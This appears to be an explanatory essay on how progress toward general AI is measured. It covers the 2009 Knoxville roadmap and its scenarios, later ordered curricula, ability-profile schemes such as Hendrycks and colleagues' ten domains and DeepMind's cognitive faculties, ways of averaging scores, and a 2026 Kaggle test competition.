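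TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* quotes Goertzel's assessment from August 2025 that the model was "a remarkable technical achievement", but that people should not mistake such improvements for progress towards AGI. He expected its successors to play supporting roles in future general systems. A year later, in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he wrote that the technology had come close enough to human-level generality to cause mass concern. It is hard to see how it came that close if none of the earlier improvements were progress.

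He uses intermediate evidence himself. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, proposes a roadmap of challenges. In 2023 he described an app that finds music for advertisements, which people had to design around a language model's weaknesses. He wrote that a system able to build this app from a one-sentence request would be a step closer to human-level ability, at least in app design. The coding agents of 2026 build much larger programs. In his 2026 appeal, he cites slowing benchmark gains as evidence against simply making language models bigger.

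### What weak results mean for a developer

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers of general systems shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. Two-thirds of an AGI system might be no more useful than two-thirds of a human brain, so poor intermediate results don't necessarily mean that a project is on the wrong path.

This advice is correct if the premises are true. Suppose an investor thinks a project has a 10% chance of being on a path to AGI. If weak early results are 95% likely on the right path and 99% likely on a wrong one, seeing them should lower the investor's estimate only to 9.6%. If weak results are only 30% likely on the right path, the estimate should fall to about 3%. Weak results don't raise the estimate in either case. The argument can explain why a sound design might produce them, but the developer needs some other reason to believe that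 the design will work.

The same reasoning makes such a programme hard to refute. If a system with eight components fails, its developers can say that it needs ten, that the list was wrong or that the components were badly connected. They can also rebuild the system and keep the theory, as happened with OpenCog. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), some developers considered rebuilding OpenCog almost from scratch around 2020 because they needed a more scalable and usable system. The new version, Hyperon, kept cognitive synergy as one of its central ideas. The technical reasons for rebuilding may have been good, but the change also postponed any test of that theory.

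A developer could make the programme easier to refute by publishing a list of components and saying in advance what should happen as the team adds them. Goertzel agreed in 2011 that people who accept a particular approach can measure progress within it. For example, they could record how often one process helps another that is stuck, or remove one component at a time and see how much worse the system performs. Cognitive synergy also predicts that, on long tasks, some later components should add more than earlier ones. In the calculation above, going from four components to six adds about 21 points on 100-step tasks, and going from six to eight adds about 47. If a team found only small, constant gains and no jump once every component on its list was in place, that would be good evidence against its version of the theory.

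Dates can help too, if they are firm. In his 2026 appeal, Goertzel says human-level AGI could emerge within 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48.

Even a finished system might not settle the dispute. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, thought that tests of final success might be relatively straightforward, but that measures of partial progress were controversial. Yet when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", the AGI Society replied that there is no generally accepted empirical test for it. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, also say that it is hard to know how close AI systems are to AGI, but they attribute this to a lack of tools, which researchers can try to build. Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the difficulty was intrinsic to general intelligence, although they said they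 would celebrate if someone found a convincing measure.

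## How is a graded roadmap of challenges built?

A graded roadmap is a set of challenges arranged by how much ability they demand. Ben Goertzel and other researchers wanted to build one for general intelligence, and met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009 to work on it. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which twelve authors published in *AI Magazine* in 2012, was the result, and it is one of the few systematic maps of the way to general intelligence. Goertzel helped to draw it even though he suspected that nobody could measure partial progress towards that goal.

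A company's technology roadmap usually connects a known starting point to a known goal through a series of milestones. The Knoxville group had neither a known starting point nor a known goal, so it modeled its roadmap on drivers' maps, which show the whole landscape and let drivers choose their own route.

### Choosing the two ends

The group adopted Nils Nilsson's goal of a machine that can learn people's jobs as its end point. Nilsson called this the "employment test", and his lecture slides list sample jobs such as convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. The group thought that human intelligence was too varied for a fine-grained measure, and that a practical goal was the most its members could agree on.

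The starting point was harder to choose, because each approach to AI assumes a different one. A logic-based program begins with concepts and rules that people have written, while a learning robot may begin with little more than a camera and motors. The group chose human development, from birth to adulthood, as a neutral scale.

### Childhood as a map

The vertical axis of the map follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages. Until age two, infants learn to perceive and move. From two to six, children acquire language and mental images but can't yet coordinate them logically. From six to adolescence, they master classes and numbers, and after that they can reason about hypothetical events.

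The horizontal axis has three parts and comes from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the child's social surroundings. "Internalization" is the change from thinking aloud to thinking silently. The "zone of proximal development" is what a child can do with help but not yet alone. "Tools of intellectual adaptation" are aids that a culture hands down, such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence is in the top right corner.

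The horizontal axis is weaker than the vertical one. Vygotsky's three ideas are not stages, since a toddler and a university student both have things they can do only with help. It is therefore unclear what moving to the right means for a system, and two researchers could easily put the same challenge in different columns.

The vertical axis has a real order, but it is based on human abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns in a text for the OECD that designers of human tests assume test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A teenager who can do algebra can almost certainly recognise a cup, but an algebra program may never have processed a picture.

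### Fourteen competencies and twelve requirements

Next, the group listed what a human-level system should be able to do in 14 areas: perception, actuation (moving and handling things), memory, learning, reasoning, planning, attention, motivation, emotion, communication, social interaction, modelling oneself and others, building or creating things, and quantitative skill. Each area has several subareas. Memory, for example, includes working memory and episodic memory (memory for particular events).

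Adams and colleagues call the list of 14 areas intuitive and say that cognitive science can't yet supply a complete one. They wanted it mainly to help teams notice areas they had overlooked. A team that starts with a test environment tends to think only of tasks that suit it, so a team with a chat window will test conversation and forget about navigation.

The group also needed a way to exclude environments that are too simple, and adopted one, with small changes, from Laird and Wray's *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010). They describe eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. For instance, the environment is complex and keeps changing, other agents affect the results, tasks can be new, and the agent exists for a long time. From these characteristics they derive twelve requirements for the system's design,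 such as using large bodies of varied knowledge, holding beliefs about things it can't currently perceive, and learning continually from experience.

The Knoxville group made the environment open, so that a system can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. It also replaced the requirement that a system keep one fixed structure for all tasks. A system may now change its structure to any extent, provided that it does so without a programmer's help.

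Laird and Wray assume that their requirements are necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. Adams and colleagues think the list is probably neither necessary nor sufficient.

### The scenarios

The group then wrote scenarios, each consisting of a set of tasks and the environment in which a system has to do them. A scenario includes both because changing the environment can change the task. For example, teams that had built self-driving cars to cross a desert had to rethink much of the problem when the next competition took place in a city.

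In the video-game scenario, a system has to learn many different games, including some that its developers have never seen. It gets the picture and sound and can press the controller's buttons, but has no access to the game's code. The game's score serves as the system's pleasure and pain signal. Examiners record both the score and how long the system took to learn. The games could range from *Pong* to *Half-Life*, although the group thought that even *Pong* might be too hard as a starting point.

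The preschool scenario puts a robot, or a character in a virtual world, in a room with areas for blocks, balls, conversation and acting. The AI doesn't have to behave exactly like a child, but it should show similar thinking. Examiners can borrow the many tests that psychologists have designed for young children.

The reading scenario follows the primary-school reading course and its normal assessments. This is harder than it sounds because the earliest books tell much of the story in pictures. Later, pupils have to criticise a text, which includes looking for misinformation and asking whether the author has been fair. In the scenario for stories and scenes, the system watches a film or cartoon and retells it in words, or reads a story and retells it as a film. Children can take the same test, so their results are easy to compare with the system's.

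In the school scenario, the system joins a real high-school class as a character on a big screen. Examiners assess its academic progress and how it approaches problems. They can also survey its classmates and measure whether its presence helps or hinders their learning.

The last scenario is the coffee test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web article *What is AGI?* (2013) traces it to a July 2007 *PC World* interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that anyone would ever build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In the group's version, the robot has to knock, explain itself to a householder unconnected with its makers, find the kitchen and the supplies, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The group thought that a ten-year-old could do this in most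 homes after a week of practice.

That makes six scenarios, although the published paper gives the total as seven. The seventh label on its map, in the top right corner, is Nilsson's employment test. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, count it the same way (HLAI is human-level AI).

The group admitted that the map had empty areas and suggested adding scenarios for artistic work, negotiation and leadership, and complicated jobs such as rescues.

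### From a competency to a task

The final step is to derive tasks from each scenario and attach a measure of performance to each task. The paper does this only for a few examples, one of which goes roughly as follows. While Sam is in the room, Ben puts a red ball in a red box. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, Ben asks him where the ball is, and the examiner asks the AI system where Sam thinks it is. The right answer is the red box.

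This task belongs to the competency area of modelling oneself and others, and to the subarea of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. The virtual preschool scenario supplies the people, the ball and the boxes, but someone still has to choose the measure. With two boxes, a guesser is right half the time, so examiners would need many variants of the story. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the system lacks theory of mind, because the task also requires it to understand language and remember where the ball was.

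Other examples compare the same system's performance under different conditions. In one, the system should learn to build a pyramid of blocks faster when the teacher adds spoken instructions to demonstrations and rewards. In another, a robot should remember events that brought unusually large or small rewards better than events at random times. A system that could already build pyramids would gain nothing from the instructions, so this kind of measure is harder to satisfy with a skill that programmers built in.

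Two tasks involve knowing that a drip coffee pot works without its lid but a percolator doesn't. A robot might work this out by simulating what hot water will do, which the paper classifies as physical reasoning, or by generalizing from many pots it has seen in use, which the paper classifies as induction. Making the coffee successfully can therefore be evidence of either competency, and examiners would need to know how the robot learned to tell which.

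### Keeping the map open to rival approaches

The group decided not to put the competencies in order, because any official order would favour one camp of researchers. Those in developmental robotics and deep learning often want a system to see and move before it uses language, whereas those who work with logic usually start with language and inference. For the same reason, the group proposed a shared map rather than a competition, whose organisers would have to decide which tasks come first or count most.

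The roadmap also let developers supply lower-level skills by hand. In the school scenario, the system receives a ready-made description of the classroom, so it doesn't have to process video or recognise speech. If the software that produces this description isn't good enough, hidden staff can write it without the students' knowledge. A team can therefore study classroom learning without waiting for someone else to solve vision. The drawback is that the staff may do some of the system's thinking. If they write "Anna looks bored" when Anna is staring out of the window, they have made a social judgment that the system was supposed to make.

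Finally, the group preferred families of tasks to single tasks, because developers can build a special-purpose program for a single task. It recommended a few dozen related, fairly broad tasks in an environment that examiners choose late. The setting could be any preschool, for example, rather than a particular one. As the group acknowledged, such a challenge is much less precise than a chess match, so two laboratories might have to agree on further details before they could compare their results.

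### The "big switch statement"

A developer can tackle a long list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each one and adding a simple controller that picks the right program. Adams and colleagues call this trick the "big switch statement", after a command in many programming languages that selects one of several pieces of code. Goertzel had the same worry in 2011 about a "grab-bag" of specialised programs.

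They reply that many of the competencies involve learning and generalising, so even a switch statement would have to choose among programs that can learn a great deal. They also do not rule out that human intelligence is itself a big switch statement.

This answers only part of the objection. A program can learn a lot within one kind of task and nothing outside it, as chess programs that teach themselves do. The scenarios offer better protection because they require competencies in combination. Someone who tests 14 areas one at a time can expect a cheat to need 14 programs. But there are

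$$\binom{14}{4}=1{,}001$$

ways to choose four areas, and a developer who wanted a separate program for every combination would soon find it cheaper to build something that combines skills.

The group makes a similar argument about making coffee. A developer could store a description of every coffee machine on the market, but not the exact movements for every kitchen, so the only economical way to pass the test is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. This argument depends on costs, which might change. If recordings of people working in kitchens became cheap enough, a developer could perhaps train a robot that makes coffee almost anywhere but can do little else.

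### Is a system that covers half the list halfway there?

Adams and colleagues say that their roadmap can't give a rigorous percentage of progress, but they offer a rough guide. If a system does well, in several scenarios, on tasks that cover 25% of the competency areas, its makers could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there.

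Whether this follows depends on how many areas a job needs at once. If a job needs $m$ of the 14 areas, chosen at random, and a system has mastered $c$ of them, the chance that it has everything the job requires is

$$\binom{c}{m}\Big/\binom{14}{m}.$$

| Areas mastered | Job needs 2 areas | Job needs 4 areas | Job needs 8 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 14 (29%) | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 7 of 14 (50%) | 23% | 3.5% | 0% |
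| 13 of 14 (93%) | 86% | 71% | 43% |

On these assumptions, a system with half the competencies could do hardly any of the jobs that need four of them, and a system that was "almost there" would fail at most jobs that need eight. But real jobs don't draw on areas at random. A system without actuation could still do a lot of office work, while one without memory would fail at nearly everything. The percentage counts every area equally, which is another reason not to read much into it.

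The reading also assumes that the missing areas can be added later. The paper quotes Laird and Wray's warning that a design that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the others. If Goertzel was right about tricky cognitive synergy, an incomplete general system would score too badly ever to demonstrate 50% coverage. The claim about 25% is the safest of the three, because "interesting progress" implies nothing about how much work remains.

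### Roadmaps that put skills in order

Two later plans were not neutral in this way and specified how one skill should build on another. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) aimed for a machine that communicates in language and learns new concepts about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. For example, it should learn subtraction easily once it has mastered addition.

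Mikolov and colleagues proposed to educate a machine, called the Learner, in a simulated "kindergarten" made entirely of text. The Learner types commands to explore a grid with walls, water and objects such as a pear or a mug. A scripted Teacher sets tasks and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The Teacher can be a very simple program that rewards the Learner only if its behaviour exactly matches one of a few stored answers. Mikolov and colleagues knew that critics would call this world artificial, and compared it to primary-school maths, where children practise on contrived problems and later use the skill in real life.

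Baroni, Joulin and colleagues developed the plan further at Facebook in *CommAI* (2017), because they believed a lack of objective measures was holding back research on general AI. In practice, the order of lessons is looser than the word "roadmap" suggests, since the Learner in *CommAI-env*, the project's software platform, gets examples of all the tasks in random order and has to solve as many as it can.

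The company GoodAI proposed a stricter roadmap. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) describes a partially ordered list of skills, in which some must come before others but some pairs can come in either order. In this order, which Piaget inspired, a system starts with a few built-in abilities, learns simple general skills from a teacher's corrections, goes on to language and independent exploration, and ends at human level. Developers may not skip to the middle. By this standard even chess is still an open problem, because the skill of existing chess programs was not built on simpler ones.

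Their main argument is that gradual teaching shortens the search for a solution. In their example, a newborn who has to get to the airport will do much better after learning to crawl and then to walk. Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, each from four options. A learner that gets a reward only at the end may have to try $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences. If a teacher confirms each correct choice, the learner needs at most 40 tries.

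Language models later became fluent by learning from huge collections of text, without a scripted Teacher or a syllabus based on Piaget, so many of these skills don't require ordered lessons. But experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier practice matters for combining skills. GoodAI may have been right that some skills prepare a system for others, though the sequence may not resemble child development as it expected.

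### Why the workshop disappointed its organisers

The organisers of the Knoxville workshop had hoped for an agreed path with milestones, but according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, who draw on Goertzel's later books, they didn't get one. Only 13 experts took part, all specialists in human-level AI, and they could agree on very little. Each tended to recommend a roadmap that fitted their own research. The organisers concluded that reaching human-level AI is like climbing a mountain with many paths, where nobody can tell which is easiest before reaching the top.

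Participants then proposed other plans. Goertzel and Yu's *From here to AGI* outlined a route through early applications in several areas at once, including video games. Adams and Banavar's *I-athlon* (2016) proposed a test with many separate parts, partly because gradual progress is hard to measure with the Turing test.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice blame the method as well as the disagreement. The map shows where the scenarios lie but has no arrows between them, so it contains no claim about which achievement leads to which. They recommend techniques from business planning in which a larger group of about 20 people links 30 to 50 possible developments with arrows. This would produce claims that could turn out to be false, but it might not produce agreement, because people who disagree about the route would presumably draw different arrows.

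### The scenarios in late 2026

Gruetzemacher and Paradice also made an early estimate of how much of the map AI had already covered. They argued in 2019 that progress in video games had called 43.75% of it into question, and that language models capable of elementary reading brought the total to "arguably over 50%". Since 43.75% is exactly 7/16, they probably divided the map into 16 squares and counted the seven that the video-game scenario touches. They warned against treating these numbers as realistic measures of progress, but thought ignoring them would be equally extreme.

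They judged the games scenario generously. One result they cite is a program that plays only *StarCraft II*, but the scenario requires one system that can learn games its developers have never seen. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 provided better evidence.

Benchmarks with other purposes give a rough idea of where AI stands on five of the seven scenarios:

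| Scenario | Closest result in 2026 | What the scenario also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, or 99.9% with an adapter | Commercial games, played from picture and sound |
| Reading | Claude Fable 5.2: 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Picture books; judging an author's fairness |
| Stories and scenes | Top five models: 96–98% on Kelly and colleagues' simple prompts | Retelling a story as a film |
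| School | The same exam result as for reading | Getting on with classmates and helping them learn |
| Employment | Claude Opus 5.5: 21.25% of projects in the Remote Labor Index | Physical work; talking to clients |

AI systems have succeeded most clearly at the academic parts of reading and school, since expert exam questions are far harder than anything in a school textbook. Employment is the furthest from complete, even though the Remote Labor Index leaves out two of the jobs on Nilsson's list, cleaner and receptionist.

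None of these results involves a robot, so they are not evidence about the coffee test or the robot version of the preschool. Some preschool tasks need only words, and a language model could answer the question about Sam and the red box. But it might do so from memory, because psychologists have published many versions of that story. Foresight Institute's *AI*, an essay from the time of the PR2 robot (about 2010), said every robot then in existence was far from passing the coffee test. It predicted usable robots within a decade and skilful ones a decade later, around 2030.

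These successes did not come in the order the map shows. A child passes through preschool before high school, but language models answered graduate-level questions while still making mistakes that a young child would avoid. One example is the failure to count the mugs without steam, and "counting observed entities" is on the group's list under quantitative skill. Gruetzemacher and Paradice say the coffee test is near the top of the map, yet the group itself says a ten-year-old could pass it.

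This supports the decision to leave the competencies unordered. It also counts against arranging the scenarios by stages of childhood, which reintroduced an order. A system's highest point on the map is weak evidence that it can do what lies below. Progress seems to have followed the supply of training material more closely than Piaget's stages of development. People have written down an enormous number of exam answers and explanations, but until recently they had little reason to record everyday tasks, such as finding the cups in someone else's kitchen, in a form that a robot could learn from.

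## How do ability profiles grade AI systems against people?

The Knoxville group listed 14 areas of competence but never said how well a system had to do in each. An ability profile can fill that gap by scoring the system against people on each ability separately. It doesn't rely on an order of stages, so it can show that a system beats most adults at mathematics but fails at something a child can do.

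*AI Evaluation* (2014) defined a cognitive ability as a property that allows someone to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. A drawback of testing abilities, it pointed out, is that the tasks are no longer clearly defined. The rules of chess determine what a chess test contains, but someone testing reasoning has to decide which questions to include.

### Performance and breadth

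In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by their performance and the range of tasks they can do. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and the next two levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles. Deep Blue ranks high for performance as a narrow system, while the chatbots of 2023 counted as general systems at the lowest level, "Emerging". Aguilera Briones writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached.

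The levels had no set of tests, so two people could place the same model on different levels with no way to settle the disagreement. Later schemes supplied a list of abilities.

### Ten abilities from research on human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities it grades come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analyses of people's test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The AI version has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

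| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
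| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has further gaps that the domain scores don't show. It scored 6 for auditory processing, with full marks for transcribing speech and two points out of three for its own voice, but zeros for rhythm, musical judgment and telling speech sounds apart. In memory retrieval, it scored zero for avoiding invented facts. One example test asks about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place.

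The definition is a list of tasks rather than a dataset, so anyone can mark a system against it with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to make it last longer than a fixed benchmark, which seems right, but it also means two careful graders can disagree. The domains divide into 47 parts, all marked in whole points, and 17 are worth only one point. The published totals come without a margin of error, so a three-point gap between two models might come from the grader, though a 30-point gap is surely real.

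The paper's scores stop at GPT-5. When the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence in September 2026, it noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. A new mathematics score could not be higher, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points. Even the proof OpenAI published that month about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would not raise it. Scores are capped because the standard is an educated adult, and the cap has the advantage that superhuman mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory.

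The choice of domains and weights matters more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with an earlier list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. The ten domains leave out six physical, sensory or specialised abilities, such as smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also starts from CHC theory, gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its measure of generality. A text-only system with perfect scores in everything else would get 50% on that measure. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the body because they wanted to measure the mind, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

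### What should a total do with a zero?

Suppose a system scores 90 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 81. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0.

The arithmetic mean suits tasks that each need only one ability. If the scores are success rates and the tasks are spread evenly over the ten abilities, this system completes 81% of them. The geometric mean suits tasks that need every ability at once. If failures are independent, the chance of success on such a task is the product of the ten success rates, so a single zero makes success impossible. An even stricter rule is to use the lowest score, so that strength in other abilities can't compensate for the weakest one.

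Most real tasks need several abilities but not all ten, so neither mean is quite right. The geometric mean also behaves oddly near zero:

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine abilities at 90, one at 1 | 81 | 57 | 1 |
| Nine abilities at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 10 |
| All ten abilities at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

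A single point in the weakest ability, which could easily be a marking error, raises the geometric mean from 0 to 57.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family,

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ are the $n$ scores. Setting $p=1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and letting $p$ approach 0 gives the geometric mean. The lower $p$ is, the less a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and calls a system coherent if the result stays high. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (The calculation starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.)

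The idea is sensible, but the number 24 depends on an arbitrary choice. The zero for memory storage would reduce half the calculation to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a floor of one-millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5 would score about 36. Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the two scales share only a maximum of 100, and the puzzles don't require a system to remember anything from the day before.

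Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. McGrew's earlier list has a single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. If one merges the two, GPT-5 scores 20% on the combined ability. Its arithmetic mean over the resulting nine domains rises only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 0% to 54%.

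Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead, since a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile, which seems the best answer to this problem. Someone who needs a translator can then ignore the score for rhythm, while someone who needs an assistant for a year-long project can rule out GPT-5 because it scored zero for memory storage.

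### DeepMind's percentile profiles

A claim that a system is "better than the average person at cognitive tasks" leaves open which people, tasks and conditions it refers to. Aguilera Briones used five families of AGI definition to test a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based purely on task performance, and it failed under *Levels of AGI* and the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. One person chose and scored all the definitions, but they clearly disagree even without the scores.

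Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), fixes more of these choices in advance. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also includes two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which require the basic ones to work together. A system might have every basic faculty and still combine them badly, and the composites are meant to capture this. But eight basic faculties make 28 possible pairs, so good results on two composites can't rule out trouble with other combinations.

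The system first does many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and difficulties. Developers have not seen the questions, and an independent party checks the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people the system beats in each faculty.

Percentiles make scores from different tests comparable, but they depend on how much people differ. If people average 70% on a test, a system that scores 75% beats 84% of them when the standard deviation of their scores is 5 points, but only 63% when it is 15. On a very easy task, such as counting mugs, most adults might score 98% or more. A system that scored 96% would rank near the bottom, even though it is nearly always right.

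Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues write that a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. Few people would pass this test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.5 in people, and if every pair of faculties did so, with bell-shaped scores, the share would be

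$$\frac{1}{10+1}\approx 9\%.$$

Most of the other 91% manage their jobs, so a score slightly below the median is poor evidence that a system can't do useful work. A complete lack of long-term memory is far more serious, because hardly any working adult has that problem.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty in a profile. First, the tasks may be poor, with prompts that are badly worded or too similar, for example. Second, the tasks may not isolate the faculty they are meant to test, or their answers may have leaked. Third, generative models answer partly at random, so results on the same task can vary widely between attempts. DeepMind has since built a benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, around this third problem. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks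 on which leading models still make mistakes.

The framework has no scores for real systems yet. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, partly because good tests of several faculties did not exist.

### What the public competition produced

DeepMind therefore held a competition for new tests on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, from March 17 to April 16, 2026. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to Burnell and Kelly's announcement, the prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

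*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. It consists of simple turn-based games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. A Claude Haiku model put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but kept building. Another game resembles a Pokémon battle in which the player must discover which creatures beat which. Five people who tried these battles found them trivial, but some leading models had difficulty with them.

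Five people are enough to show that a game is easy, but too few to place a system on a percentile scale, because each person accounts for 20 points. The battles also require observation, pattern recognition and deciding when to stop exploring, so a loss doesn't show which ability failed. Turn Bench's designer doubts that the results would apply to practical work.

The same designer had the appealing idea of testing metacognition by having models bet on their answers instead of stating how confident they are. If a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3 and passing costs nothing, a player maximising expected winnings should answer only when at least 75% sure. The choice to answer or pass then shows whether the player acts as if it is that confident.

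*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, which tests planning with staff rotas. A program calculates the best possible rota, and models get a score out of 100 relative to it. The average score across models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on small problems (97.7 to 88.1) and medium ones (85.4 to 53.6), but lower on large ones (31.2 to 47.6). One number may therefore not be enough to describe even a single ability such as planning.

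The judging also drew a complaint. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech, repeats the charge that a grand prize went to "blatant AI slop". An AI-written test can still be good, so the charge would matter mainly if nobody had checked the questions.

### Do tools count as part of the system?

Hendrycks and colleagues call some common workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. A model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of earlier work, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and won't scale to weeks of accumulated context, and that search can't replace a model's memory of its own experience.

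Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a score for the model alone wouldn't describe what people use. The researchers acknowledge two drawbacks. A model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter. And if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

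Whether to test an AI system with its external memory depends on what the profile is for. A company that wants to know whether an assistant will remember last month's corrections should test the product as sold, whether the memory is in the model or in a file of notes. A researcher who wants to know why the assistant forgets has to remove the notes and test again. In both cases, the scores in a profile should come from a single system, because a profile that takes its mathematics score from one model and its speech score from another describes a system that nobody has built. The AGI Society makes this point about the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a stronger internal model than Astra, although Astra helped to verify it.

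### Do human categories fit machines?

The best reason to use human categories is that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Testing whether a machine can do what people can do requires a list of human abilities, and psychologists have spent a century compiling and testing one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, so the categories don't require a machine to work like a brain.

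The CHC abilities are patterns in how people differ, and models may differ in other ways. The standard structure of human abilities did not fit the language models that Ilić and Gignac studied. The same task can also measure different things in people and models. Repeating a list of nonsense words tests a person's working memory because they have to hold the words in mind, but a language model can consult the list in its input. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text. One might infer from such a score that a person could keep track of a complicated argument, but it would be rash to infer this about GPT-4.

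Some machine abilities have no human counterpart. Language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues add this to their list as a separate kind of perception. They expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines. They also admit that researchers have yet to show what a weakness in each faculty means for practical work. ADeLe's profiles avoid part of the problem because they are based on ratings of what each question demands, although those ratings also draw on human psychology.

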